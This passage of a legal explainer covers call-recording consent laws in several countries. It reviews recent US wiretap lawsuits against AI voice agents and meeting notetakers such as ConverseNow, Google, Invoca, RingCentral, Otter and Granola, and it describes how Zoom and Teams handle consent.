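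### The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

In the UK, a participant may generally record a call secretly for personal use. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 prohibits making a call's contents available, during transmission, to anyone other than the sender or intended recipient. This doesn't stop participants from recording, but it might apply to a vendor that receives the audio live. The act allows such an interception if both sides of the call consent. Regulations from 2018 also let businesses intercept calls on their own systems for listed purposes, such as keeping evidence of transactions or checking service standards, if they make all reasonable efforts to inform the system's users.

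A UK business that records conversations also has to comply with data protection law. When the UK left the EU, it kept its own version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The business must tell people who is recording, why, on what legal basis and for how long it will keep the data. It can record secretly only in rare cases, such as the investigation of a suspected crime.

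Canada's Criminal Code is a one-party consent law. Section 184 prohibits intercepting private communications unless the originator or the intended recipient consents, expressly or by implication, so individuals may secretly record their own calls. Businesses generally need the other person's knowledge and consent under PIPEDA, the federal privacy act. The federal privacy commissioner's guidance for customer calls is to announce the recording and its purpose at the start, and to offer callers who object an alternative, such as an unrecorded call or a visit to a branch. Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have their own privacy laws for businesses.

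Australia has two layers of law. The federal interception act of 1979 prohibits listening to or recording a call as it passes over a telecommunications system without the speaker's knowledge. The act applies to participants too, but it requires only knowledge, not consent, so an announcement at the start of the call will normally satisfy it. State and territory laws govern recordings made outside the system, such as with a second device held next to a phone. Victoria and Queensland let a participant record secretly. New South Wales generally requires the main parties' consent, with exceptions that include recording to protect one's own lawful interests. A bot-free notetaker could fall under either layer, depending on where it picks up the sound. A business covered by the federal Privacy Act must also take reasonable steps to tell people what it is collecting and why.

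### One meeting in Texas, Berlin and London

Suppose Dana hosts a video call from Austin, Texas. Luis joins on a laptop in Berlin, and Priya dials in by phone from London. Dana's employer wants a recording and an AI summary.

| | Texas | Berlin | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agreement to recording is needed | One participant's, so Dana's is enough | Every speaker's | Dana's for a recording of her own, but possibly everyone's if a vendor receives the audio live |
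| What the business must tell people | Nothing, under the wiretap rules | Who is recording, why, the legal basis, how long it keeps the data, and their rights | Much the same as in Berlin |
| What happens if someone changes their mind | Dana's consent still suffices | The business must stop processing that person's data and may have to delete earlier passages | Much the same as in Berlin |

The GDPR and its British counterpart can apply to a Texas company that offers goods or services to people in Europe. It is less certain that Germany could prosecute Dana for turning on a notetaker in Austin. Germany would clearly have jurisdiction if Luis turned on his own notetaker in Berlin.

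One procedure can satisfy all three sets of rules. Before the meeting, Dana's employer chooses its legal basis for each use of the data and writes down its reasons. It also signs a data processing contract that bars the vendor from training on the call. The invitation names the employer and the vendor, states the purpose and retention period, and tells people how to refuse, withdraw or object. Because Priya may not have read it, Dana repeats the main points aloud.

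The notetaker stays off while Dana asks Luis and Priya, one at a time, whether they agree to an AI service recording and transcribing the call. It starts only after both agree, and Dana then asks them to confirm so that their answers are on the recording. If either refuses, the meeting goes ahead and Dana takes notes by hand. Refusing must not disadvantage them, which is harder to guarantee if Luis's manager is also on the call and favours recording.

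During the call, Luis sees an indicator on the screen and Priya hears a periodic tone that Dana has explained. Anyone who joins late gets the same question, and the notetaker stays paused until they answer. If Luis withdraws consent after twenty minutes, the simplest response is to stop the notetaker for everyone, then delete or anonymise his earlier remarks unless the employer has another ground to keep them. The recording ends with the meeting, and Dana has to ask for consent again next time.

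## Is the AI company a party to the call or an eavesdropper?

The question is unsettled in California. Federal trial judges there have let several lawsuits over AI phone tools go ahead, reasoning that a vendor is an outsider to the call if it could use callers' words for its own purposes. Most of these rulings came before either side had presented evidence, so the judges decided what a caller may sue over without deciding what the companies did. Vendors and their customers have stronger defences under the federal Wiretap Act.

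The vendor's status matters most under section 631 of CIPA, which applies only to outsiders and those who help them. Dana's notetaker vendor and Dana's employer may both be liable under that section if the vendor is an outsider, but neither is liable if the vendor counts as part of Dana's side of the call.

A vendor could persuade a court that it was part of the call and still lose because it recorded without consent. In *Warden v. Kahn* (1979), the California Court of Appeal held that section 631 does not apply to a participant who records, but called section 632 "a different matter". A federal court in California explained in *Turner v. Nuance Communications, Inc.* (2024) that only an outsider can eavesdrop under section 632. A participant can still be liable under that section for recording.

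### A tape recorder and an extension telephone

The argument draws on two California decisions from before the internet. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), Robert Ulrich taped his phone call with Harold Rogers and later let other people hear parts of it. The Court of Appeal rejected Rogers's claim under section 631. It reasoned that people always know the person they are talking to is listening, and that "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation."

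In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked Clark to listen on an extension telephone while she spoke to her ex-husband, who didn't know anyone else was on the line. The California Supreme Court held that the ex-husband had a claim. It distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live, and added that the auditor could be "a person or mechanical device".

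An AI call service resembles both the tape recorder and Clark. It keeps a record for its customer, as Ulrich's machine did, but it usually runs on another company's computers. If it transcribes live, that company receives the words as people speak, as Clark did. The company may also be able to use the recording, a possibility the court in *Rogers* did not have to consider.

### The extension test and the capability test

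Under the extension test, a vendor that acts only as its customer's tool is part of the customer's side of the conversation. The leading case, *Graham v. Noom* (2021), concerned software from FullStory that let Noom replay visitors' keystrokes, clicks and scrolling on its website. FullStory stored the data on its own servers, but the plaintiffs did not allege that FullStory itself used the data. The court compared the software to Ulrich's tape recorder. On this reasoning, a company that may record its own conversations may also use a vendor's tool to record them.

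The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a similar suit over Papa John's website in June 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping*, the court held that a party cannot be liable under section 631 for eavesdropping on its own conversation. That protects the website's owner, but it doesn't establish when the owner's vendor is protected too.

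Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. Judge Charles Breyer adopted this test in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), and *Turner* sets out two reasons for it. First, Section 631 has a separate clause that prohibits using what an eavesdropper learned, and that clause would be nearly redundant if a vendor had to use the data to count as an eavesdropper. Second, the California Supreme Court in *Ribas* treated Clark's unannounced listening as the violation and didn't consider what Clark intended to do with the information.

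*Javier* leaves a vendor two ways to argue that it is not an eavesdropper. It can show that it lacks the capability to use the record for anything except its customer's purposes, or that services like its own are so common that people effectively speak to the vendor directly when they speak to its customer. Nuance did not try the second argument, which may become more attractive as AI transcription spreads. Even then, a caller who knows that many companies use such services may not know that the company they are speaking to does.

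The main weakness of the extension test is that it makes the caller's rights depend on what the vendor does after hearing the call. Even if Clark had promised never to repeat what he heard, the ex-husband's conversation would no longer have been private. Callers can't see how the vendor uses the data, and a plaintiff may not find out until well into a lawsuit.

The capability test arguably punishes a company for something it never did. Almost any company that stores data could find another use for it. CIPA is also a criminal statute, and courts normally resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Mondaq's *California Federal Court Narrows CIPA "In Transit" Liability* describes an October 2025 website-tracking case, *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, in which the judge relied on that principle. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) adds the constitutional objection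 that federal courts can hear only cases about concrete injuries, and the mere ability to misuse data may not be one. It relies on *Popa*, in which the plaintiff lacked standing to sue over routine tracking that collected no embarrassing or otherwise private information.

Those objections are serious, but they are weaker when a service listens to a phone call. The capability test determines only whether the vendor is an outsider, and the plaintiff still has to prove that the vendor intercepted the call. What people say to a bank or a dentist is also much more private than where they click on a shop's website.

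### A pizza order in Delano

The most detailed application of the capability test to a voice agent is *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the federal court for the Northern District of California. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave her name, address and credit card information, believing that Domino's was the only other party to the call.

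According to her complaint, the call had gone to servers belonging to ConverseNow, whose AI assistants take phone orders at more than a thousand stores in 43 states. Nobody told her that the company was involved. Its human staff could also listen in to finish complicated orders and help train the system to handle similar ones.

Much of the complaint consisted of ConverseNow's own statements. On its website, the company advertised the millions of live conversations it processed each month and said that "our self-learning system evolves even faster every day". In its privacy policy, it listed improving its "ordering platform, advertisements, products, and services" as one of its uses of the information.

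On August 11, 2025, Judge Susan Illston refused to dismiss the case. She adopted the capability test and found that Taylor had alleged enough to treat ConverseNow as a third party. The statements about learning from calls distinguished ConverseNow from FullStory, which allegedly did nothing with Noom's data except supply it to Noom. Taylor also alleged actual use, so ConverseNow might well have lost this argument under the extension test too.

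ConverseNow also argued that it was a party because Domino's routed the calls to it, so callers never reached Domino's. The judge was not persuaded, because customers phoned Domino's and thought they were talking to Domino's. The complaint also described interception in real time, since the AI assistant joined within seconds, and ConverseNow had "custom-tailored" its technology to the chain's phone system, so it could hardly have intercepted the calls by accident.

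The section 632 claim depended on whether a pizza order could be confidential. Judge Illston ruled that the personal and financial details Taylor had given were enough to allege a confidential communication at this stage. ConverseNow had argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms," which the judge called flippant. A restaurant or shop that takes payment by phone therefore can't assume its calls are too ordinary to be covered by section 632.

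### Google and Invoca

*Ambriz v. Google* concerns a service that supplies other companies' call centres with a virtual agent, which can speak to callers or assist the human staff who do. In June 2024, the court dismissed the first complaint, which was about a call to Verizon, because CIPA exempts telephone companies and Google had acted as Verizon's agent. The judge allowed the plaintiff to amend the complaint, and the new version also covered calls to other businesses, including a home improvement chain.

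That complaint survived a motion to dismiss in February 2025. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the court applied the reasoning in *Javier* and rejected Google's arguments that it merely supplied a tool and had not trained on the calls. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) likewise concludes that capability alone may be enough for suits against other vendors to survive dismissal. The case was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the plaintiffs were opposing a further motion to dismiss. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports their argument that Google could not rely on consent derived from its customers' policies.

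Invoca, which sells software for analysing phone calls, has lost similar motions in three of California's four federal districts. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, AT&T customers alleged that the software recorded their calls and fed them to an AI system. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes the output as dashboards, reports and searchable transcripts for the business. On November 17, 2025, Judge Hernán Vera applied the capability test and let the case proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025), the plaintiffs had alleged that Invoca used the calls for its own purposes and was more than AT&T's agent.

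An earlier case against the company, *Busby v. Invoca, Inc.* (2025), also shows the limits of a standard announcement. Callers to the television companies DISH and DirecTV had heard that those companies would record the calls for quality assurance. Invoca argued that the plaintiffs had not properly alleged a lack of consent, but the judge disagreed because the announcements did not request or obtain consent for Invoca's alleged recording.

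### The dental clinic and the federal exception

Megan Lisota phoned her dental clinic several times over two years to ask about appointments. The clinic was part of a chain that used Heartland Dental for administrative services, and Heartland had moved its clinics to a phone system from RingCentral. The system transcribed calls live, summarised them and analysed callers' tone. Lisota sued both companies under the federal Wiretap Act, alleging that she had never agreed to any of this.

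In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), Judge Lindsay Jenkins of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois held that Lisota had standing because secret listening was close enough to intrusion upon seclusion, a long-established privacy tort. But the claim failed because the Wiretap Act's definition of an interception excludes equipment that a communication service provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business".

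Courts disagree about how broad that exception is. Some apply it to anything a provider does for a legitimate business purpose, while others require the interception to be connected to the provider's ability to deliver its service. Judge Jenkins found that RingCentral qualified even under the narrower reading. According to the complaint, the company sold an "AI-powered business communications platform", and it could not supply live transcripts and summaries without listening to calls.

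Training on the calls did not change the result. The judge considered it at least "incidental" to the service, because RingCentral used the data to maintain and improve its products. She contrasted this with cases in which Google and Facebook allegedly scanned private messages to target advertising, which may pay for an email service but does not make it work better.

The weak point in this reasoning is that a provider largely controls how it describes its business. If it advertises AI analysis as the product, analysing calls starts to look necessary. Lisota amended her complaint to argue that the AI features were optional additions to an ordinary phone service (lawsnap's *Is Your AI Phone System Wiretapping Your Customers?*). Judge Jenkins dismissed the case again on July 24, 2026. She rejected the claim that the companies' argument would leave the exception with no limit, according to Busch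 in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. This time the dismissal was with prejudice, so Lisota cannot file the claim again in that court (Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*).

*Lisota* and *Taylor* can both be right because Lisota sued only under the federal act and Taylor only under CIPA. Congress left states free to adopt stricter rules than the federal ones. The CIPA exemption that helped Google in the first round of *Ambriz* is for telephone companies. A California patient with the same complaint as Lisota could sue under section 631, and RingCentral's federal win would not decide that claim. Farley and Saladrigas expect future suits to cluster where plaintiffs can add a state wiretapping claim.

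Whether the vendor is a party also matters less under the federal act, since Domino's could consent to ConverseNow's listening. Unlike the one-party consent rule, the exception in *Lisota* protects only providers of a communication service. Lisota accepted that RingCentral was one. A company that only analyses calls on someone else's phone system, or sends a bot into someone else's video meeting, would have to show that it qualifies.

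### Allegations and evidence

*Taylor*, *Ambriz* and *Valencia* are all rulings on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. None of them is a finding that a vendor illegally intercepted a call. They still matter in practice, because a company that can't end a class action early has to pay for a long case or settle.

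Vendors have done better at summary judgment, when plaintiffs need evidence. Mayer Brown's *CIPA Claims Stumble at Summary Judgment* (2025) describes two website cases that the defendants won without a trial. In *Torres v. Prudential*, a vendor recorded what people typed and clicked on an insurance form, and some of its employees could view replays for troubleshooting. Section 631 prohibits reading a communication while it is in transit, but this data became readable only after the system had stored and reassembled it. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, the Ninth Circuit found no evidence that a chat vendor had read customers' messages. At best, the evidence showed that it could.

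AI phone services will find that defence harder to use. A voice agent has to interpret a caller's words during the call to answer them, and a live transcript is readable within moments. The vendor could argue that software which converts speech to text does not "read" anything in the sense the legislature meant. In *Torres*, the judge required an attempt to understand the substance of a communication. The reference in *Ribas* to a "mechanical device" weighs against the vendor's argument, and the early rulings on AI phone tools did not have to resolve the issue on evidence.

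One case about actual phone calls has reached judgment on a different ground. In June 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Papa John's and its call centre operator, Cognizant, holding that section 632.7 does not apply when one side of a call uses an internet phone system (*Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones*, Daily Journal, 2026). Many AI phone services probably run on such systems, so the ruling could remove one of the easiest claims against them. However, other judges don't have to follow it, and section 632 has no similar limit.

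An appeals court could settle which test applies, but lawyers were still waiting for appellate guidance on CIPA in early 2026, according to Cardinal's *Website Tracking in Limbo*. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Gutierrez* is unpublished and doesn't bind other courts. SB 690 left section 631 as it was, so the legislature hasn't settled the matter either.

### What training on calls does to the "tool" argument

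*Balletto v. American Honda*, which *Turner* recounts, shows how much training can matter. The plaintiff first alleged that Salesforce analysed customer chats on Honda's behalf and made live transcripts. The court dismissed the claim because nothing suggested that Salesforce could use the chats except to supply them to Honda. The amended complaint concerned the same chat service but added that Salesforce sent the chats to its own data platform and could use them to improve and develop its products. The court let the amended claim proceed.

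Suppose that Dana's notetaker transcribes a call in California. The vendor's likely status depends on what it can do with the transcript.

| Vendor's position | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| It has no technical means of using the call for itself | Tool | Tool |
| It could use the call, but has promised not to and does not | Tool | Probably a third party |
| It trains its models on the call | Probably a third party | Third party |

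The outcome in the middle row is the hardest to predict. A contract might persuade a judge that the vendor lacks the capability in any practical sense, but *Javier* compares the vendor to a tape recorder, which cannot use a recording for itself regardless of any contract. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies either to disable training on customers' calls and prohibit it by contract, or to announce that a third party operates the AI agent. It warns that some courts may require both.

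A vendor that wants to rely on the first row has to design its product accordingly. It could process each customer's audio separately, delete its own copy when the call ends, and encrypt stored transcripts with keys that only the customer holds. Its support staff would then have no access unless the customer granted it. These measures cost money and deprive the vendor of useful data, although it could still train its models on staged calls or on recordings from people who separately agreed.

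Vendors also need to check their own publicity because, according to Farley and Saladrigas, plaintiffs' lawyers search it for references to model training. ConverseNow's boast about its self-learning system shows the risk. A vendor that never trains on calls but keeps a standard sentence about "improving our services" in its privacy policy takes on legal risk for no benefit. Removing the sentence won't help a vendor that does train on calls, since the training would come out in the lawsuit.

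### Can an AI agent be a party, or give consent?

The courts in these cases considered whether the company behind the software, ConverseNow or Google, was an outsider to the call. They did not treat the AI system as a participant with its own legal position.

Under federal law, a participant in a call is a party to it even if the caller meant to reach someone else, as Judge Jenkins noted in *Lisota*. If Heartland's call centre staff had answered Lisota's calls, Heartland would have been a party and could have consented to RingCentral's listening. By the same reasoning, a voice agent's operator could be a party to every call the agent answers. ConverseNow made much the same argument under California law and failed. A vendor that listens in the background has a weaker claim to be a participant. Courts are split on whether a company that only supplies the technology can be a party, so Judge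 Jenkins left that question open.

Another Ninth Circuit decision suggests that users can't always treat a tool and the company behind it as separate parties. People who had installed a browser extension sued its owner, Gen Digital, arguing that they knew the extension was a party to their browsing but did not know the company was. They lost because they failed to allege that Gen Digital was not a party, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025). The decision might help a notetaker vendor if Dana sued it, since Dana chose the product, but it would help much less against Priya, who installed nothing.

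Whether an agent can give consent is even less settled. In *Lisota*, nobody had shown whether Heartland had authority to consent for the dental office, and the judge did not decide the point. The same problem arises with AI agents. Suppose Dana's agent phones a restaurant, hears that the restaurant records its calls, and says "That's fine." The consent should count as Dana's if Dana authorised the agent to give it, perhaps through a setting that covers recorded calls. But the restaurant cannot tell from the agent's voice whether such a setting exists.

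In California, an AI agent that records a confidential call to a restaurant needs the consent of the employee who answers, no matter who the law regards as the caller.

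## How do meeting notetakers get consent, and where do they fall short?

Most meeting notetakers get clear agreement from only one person, the user who turned them on. The other participants get at most a notice, and some products let the user decide whether they get one. Zoom and Microsoft Teams can require each participant to agree before speaking, but Microsoft leaves its version off by default. Lawsuits against Otter, whose bot joins meetings as a visible participant, and Granola, whose software never appears in them, centre on the lack of consent from other participants.

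### From the calendar to the waiting room

Suppose Dana connects Otter to a work calendar a month before a video call with Luis and Priya, which may take one click if Dana signs in with a work account. At that point, only Dana knows about the notetaker and has agreed to it. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), Otter then joins every meeting on the calendar, including ones the user declined, and emails notes to the attendees, which prompts others to connect their own accounts.

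Otter can email Luis and Priya before the meeting to tell them about the notetaker. But *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), the original complaint in the litigation against the company, alleges that this feature is off unless the account holder turns it on. If Dana never did, Luis and Priya would arrive unaware of the notetaker.

When the call starts, the bot asks to join. According to the complaint, if the host has no Otter account, Otter asks only the host for permission. If the host has connected an account, as Dana has, the bot may join without asking anyone.

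By default, Teams tries to detect outside bots and holds them in the waiting room, whatever the meeting's other settings, according to Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization*. The organizer, or sometimes a presenter, then sees a warning and has to admit the bot deliberately. Detection misses some bots and occasionally flags a human, whom the organizer can mark as "not a bot". Administrators can also set Teams to turn away every bot it detects, according to Microsoft's *Admin policy to automatically block identified external meeting bots from joining meetings* (2026). That option is off by default, and Microsoft expected to finish releasing it worldwide by the end of November.

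The host's click shows only that the host knew about the bot and accepted it. UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026) reports that Joseph Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, calls one host consenting for everybody the "single-consent" model and considers it precarious in all-party states. Luis may have seen the bot arrive, but Priya, who is on the phone, hasn't seen it, and neither of them has agreed to it.

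### What participants see, and what they press

Luis can tell from a bot's name in the attendee list that something is taking notes, but little else. The *Brewer* complaint alleges that Otter's bot neither notifies participants that it is sending their data to Otter in real time nor gives them a link to the privacy policy.

The platforms' own AI features can get consent more reliably because the platform controls everyone's microphone. According to Zoom's *User Transparency and Notice*, a lit icon in the corner of the window shows that an AI feature is on, and hovering over it shows which one. Zoom used to ask less of participants. A customer's forum post, *Zoom AI Companion* (2024), complained that participants had to acknowledge a recording or leave, but an AI summary only produced a pop-up. By January 2026, Stanford University was telling staff and students that everyone in a meeting with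 Zoom's AI features on would have to agree or leave.

Universities describe slightly different consequences for someone who doesn't agree. College of Western Idaho's *Zoom AI Companion* says the person can ask the host to turn the feature off, stay without speaking or sharing video, or leave. According to UC Davis' *Zoom AI Companion at a Glance*, Zoom removes the person, who then has to rejoin. Account settings or product changes may explain the difference.

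Teams has a similar requirement for its own recordings and transcripts, called explicit consent. The setting is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Manage Teams recording policies for meetings and events*, and Teams then includes everyone in the recording without asking for consent. When the setting is on, participants must agree before they can unmute, turn on a camera or share content. In 2024, Microsoft extended the setting to Copilot, its AI assistant, so a company can ask for consent before Copilot processes a conversation, even if no transcript is saved.

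In Teams meetings with explicit consent on, Teams mutes phone participants once recording starts and lets them press 1 to agree or 2 to refuse and stay muted. When Microsoft introduced explicit consent for one-to-one calls, it treated ordinary phone lines as "auto consented" and promised proper support later, according to Microsoft's *New policy setting to require explicit consent for recording and transcription*. On such a call, the system would register an agreement that the person on the phone had never given. That is worse than a blank record because an employer might rely on it.

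Microsoft is also releasing a Teams consent screen that appears before anyone joins a meeting. Everyone, including the organizer, must accept the terms to enter, and Teams logs each acceptance, according to Microsoft's *Configure mandatory participant consent before joining meetings* (2026). This means people are asked before recording begins. But the feature is off by default, each company using it writes its own terms, and the announcement lists only computer and mobile apps, so Priya may still need a spoken request for consent.

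| Product | Does it ask the other participants? | What can someone who objects do? |
|---|---|---|
| Teams' own recording | Only if the organization turns on explicit consent | With explicit consent on, refuse and stay muted |
| Zoom's AI features | Yes, as universities described them in 2026 | Ask the host to turn them off, stay silent or leave |
| Otter, as alleged in 2025 | No, except a host who has no account | Ask the host to turn it off, or leave |
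| Granola, as alleged in 2026 | No, but the user can turn on a notice | Ask the user to stop, after somehow learning of it |

The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* allege that Google turned on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. A judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because they hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed, and they have since amended it, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026).

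### Late arrivals and objections

In a Teams meeting with explicit consent on, someone who dials in late gets the same choice between 1 and 2 as everyone else. If the meeting uses an outside bot, someone has to ask the latecomer for consent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026), an article by two lawyers, suggests a roll call in which participants agree one by one, with set procedures for latecomers and for people who object or change their minds.

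Products differ most in what participants can do if they object. According to the *Brewer* complaint, only the host can turn off Otter during a meeting, whereas its rival Read AI lets any participant stop the recording, even without an account. The law firm Morrison Foerster (MoFo) advises vendors to consider offering such a control and to test it regularly. La Salle University's *Zoom AI Companion Services* explains that participants can ask the host to turn off Zoom's AI features but that the host may refuse.

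Muting people who refuse to be recorded keeps their voices out of the recording, but they can no longer take part in the conversation. Someone who needs to negotiate a price might press "agree" just to be able to speak. That click is still evidence of consent, but it would be stronger evidence if they could have refused and kept talking.

Letting anyone stop the notetaker also has a drawback. According to Bloomberg Government, these tools help people with different abilities and people who speak different languages. If Luis objects to a stored transcript and a colleague needs captions to follow the call, live captions that aren't saved would help the colleague and address most of Luis's objection. That requires a product with separate controls for captions, storage and summaries.

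### The summary that arrives afterwards

In September 2024 Alex Bilzerian, a machine-learning engineer, had a Zoom call with a venture capital firm. Otter later emailed him a transcript that continued for hours after the call had formally ended. In it, the investors discussed what he described as "strategic failures and cooked metrics", UC Today reports. The investors apologised, and the deal fell through. Otter responded that its users "have full control over conversation sharing permissions."

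Someone at the firm may well have agreed to record the call with Bilzerian and share the notes, but that doesn't mean the investors agreed to record their private discussion, let alone send it to him. They were still on Zoom during that discussion, so a bot that leaves only when the session closes would have kept recording. Software could instead pause when the last outside guest leaves and ask whether to continue.

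Teams handles its own recordings more cautiously. According to Microsoft, Teams saves them to the organizer's company storage, and guests can view them only if someone explicitly shares them. This would have prevented an accident like Bilzerian's, but it also means that Luis and Priya, as outsiders, may be unable to check the record of what they said.

A transcript can also end up in court. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) points out that AI transcripts keep the jokes, offhand remarks and quickly corrected statements that human minutes leave out. The other side in a lawsuit can demand the full transcript. PYMNTS cites the law firm Fisher Phillips, which finds that plaintiffs' lawyers in employment cases now routinely ask for meeting transcripts and summaries. Courts may not trust these records, though. Bloomberg Government mentions a 2024 case in which a federal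 court in South Carolina declined to consider automatic transcripts because they contained errors.

### In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation

Justin Brewer, a California resident with no Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting on February 24, 2025, in which another participant used Otter. His complaint alleges that he had no reason to suspect that Otter, rather than the account holder, would obtain and keep what he said, and that nobody told him Otter would train its AI on it. These claims do not depend on whether he noticed the bot.

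The court combined his case with three others filed in August and September 2025. The combined complaint alleges that Otter's bot joins meetings automatically, records them, takes screenshots and creates voiceprints that identify speakers across meetings, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs rely heavily on Otter's privacy policy. As *Brewer* quotes the policy, Otter disclosed that it trained its AI on "de-identified audio recordings" and on transcripts that "may contain Personal Information". Otter also told account holders to make sure they had "the necessary permissions" from co-workers, friends and others. It kept data for as long as its purposes required, including training, which has no obvious end date.

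In seeking dismissal, Otter mainly argued that it can't be an outsider intercepting the call because it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury concrete enough for a federal lawsuit, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Otter's chief executive, Sam Liang, had made a broader case in an October 2025 interview with TechCrunch, which UC Today quotes: "If they accuse us, then they could accuse everyone else". He argued that people who want AI's help have to put AI in their meetings.

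Liang is right that the plaintiffs' theory could apply to much of the industry, but that doesn't make the practice lawful. A better argument for vendors is that Dana knows who is coming to the meeting and can speak to them beforehand, while Otter has no relationship with Luis or Priya. It's reasonable to expect Dana to ask for permission to take notes, but less so to rely on Dana for permission to train Otter's AI, since Dana may not know about the training and couldn't answer Luis's questions about it. Otter also chooses the default settings. ZwillGen advises vendors either to get consent themselves or to build the product so that no one can use it without getting consent.

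Miller (2026) reported in *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* that Judge Eumi K. Lee heard Otter.ai's motion to dismiss on August 3, 2026, and was "not persuaded" that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Her August 13 order let the main claims proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The fullest claim-by-claim account is O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*.

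| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Goes ahead |
| CIPA wiretapping | Goes ahead for every California plaintiff |
| Illinois biometric law | Goes ahead |
| Federal and state computer-access laws | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs alleged no loss of the kind these laws cover |
| Invasion of privacy | Goes ahead only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |

The plaintiffs may amend most of the dismissed claims. On the privacy claims, several plaintiffs had called their conversations "sensitive" without explaining why, and the judge found that this did not establish a reasonable expectation of privacy.

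The judge found it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper under CIPA because it allegedly kept conversations and used them to develop its own AI. That allegation would probably count against Otter under either the extension test or the capability test, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a vendor that could train on meetings but doesn't is also an eavesdropper.

The federal claim's survival is more surprising, because the account holder's consent would normally defeat it. The plaintiffs relied on the exception for recordings made to commit a further crime or tort. They argued that taking their words to train commercial AI was a separate wrong from the recording itself, and Judge Lee found the theory plausible. If the evidence supports it, a vendor that trains on meetings could be liable even when every participant is in a one-party consent state. According to O'Connell, federal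 damages can reach the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day.

O'Connell, a consultant to wealth management firms, also concludes that the ruling puts Otter's customers at risk. The order doesn't decide whether customers are liable, since none of them is a defendant, but an employer that turned on a notetaker for its whole staff would be an obvious target for a claim under section 631's aiding clause. The plaintiffs still have to prove what Otter did with their conversations.

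### Granola and the meeting with no bot

*Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in the same court on July 30, 2026, concerns a bot-free notetaker that captures audio from Zoom, Teams and Google Meet calls on the user's computer. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the complaint quotes Granola's marketing: "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

Granola can notify people through a message in the meeting chat and a watermark on the user's video. Both are off by default, and Granola leaves customers to decide what notice or consent they need. It also uses anonymized data from users on its free and business plans to improve its models unless they individually opt out. Luis cannot opt out because he has no account. Users who opt out get no guarantee about data Granola has already used, and Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that nobody can extract information from a model after training.

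Consent is harder to show without a bot because there is less to infer it from. If Luis sees a notetaker in the attendee list and keeps talking, Dana's employer can argue that he accepted it. If he sees nothing, staying on the call doesn't show that he agreed to be recorded, so the employer would need other evidence, such as a message in the chat or Dana's question and Luis's answer in the transcript. The optional notices help only if people notice them in time. A chat message sent after transcription starts is late, and Priya can see neither the chat nor a watermark.

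Granola's defense is that it saves no audio and supplies notices for customers to use. A user who always tells people about the tool may get better consent than one who relies on them noticing a silent bot in a list of twenty names. But the design does nothing to make users tell people, and the marketing suggests that some customers choose Granola to avoid doing so. Section 631 can also still apply when no audio is kept.

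The day before the Otter ruling, Barnes & Thornburg doubted that the federal claim against Granola would survive, because the torts in the complaint seemed to consist of the recording itself. Judge Lee's order makes the federal claim look stronger, although another judge need not follow it. If that claim failed, the case would rest on California law with a named plaintiff who lives in Florida, which would make a nationwide class action much harder.

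The platforms' new bot controls don't affect notetakers that listen to a participant's speakers without joining the meeting. Microsoft Teams can stop a bot in the waiting room, but this software never enters it. A company that only blocks visible bots may push its staff towards tools that other participants can't see.

### The separate claim over voiceprints

A company could get everyone's permission to record a call and still break the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which covers measuring someone's voice, whereas wiretap law covers who hears a conversation. BIPA requires written notice and written consent, so a spoken "yes" at the start of a call isn't enough. The company also needs a policy on how long it keeps the data.

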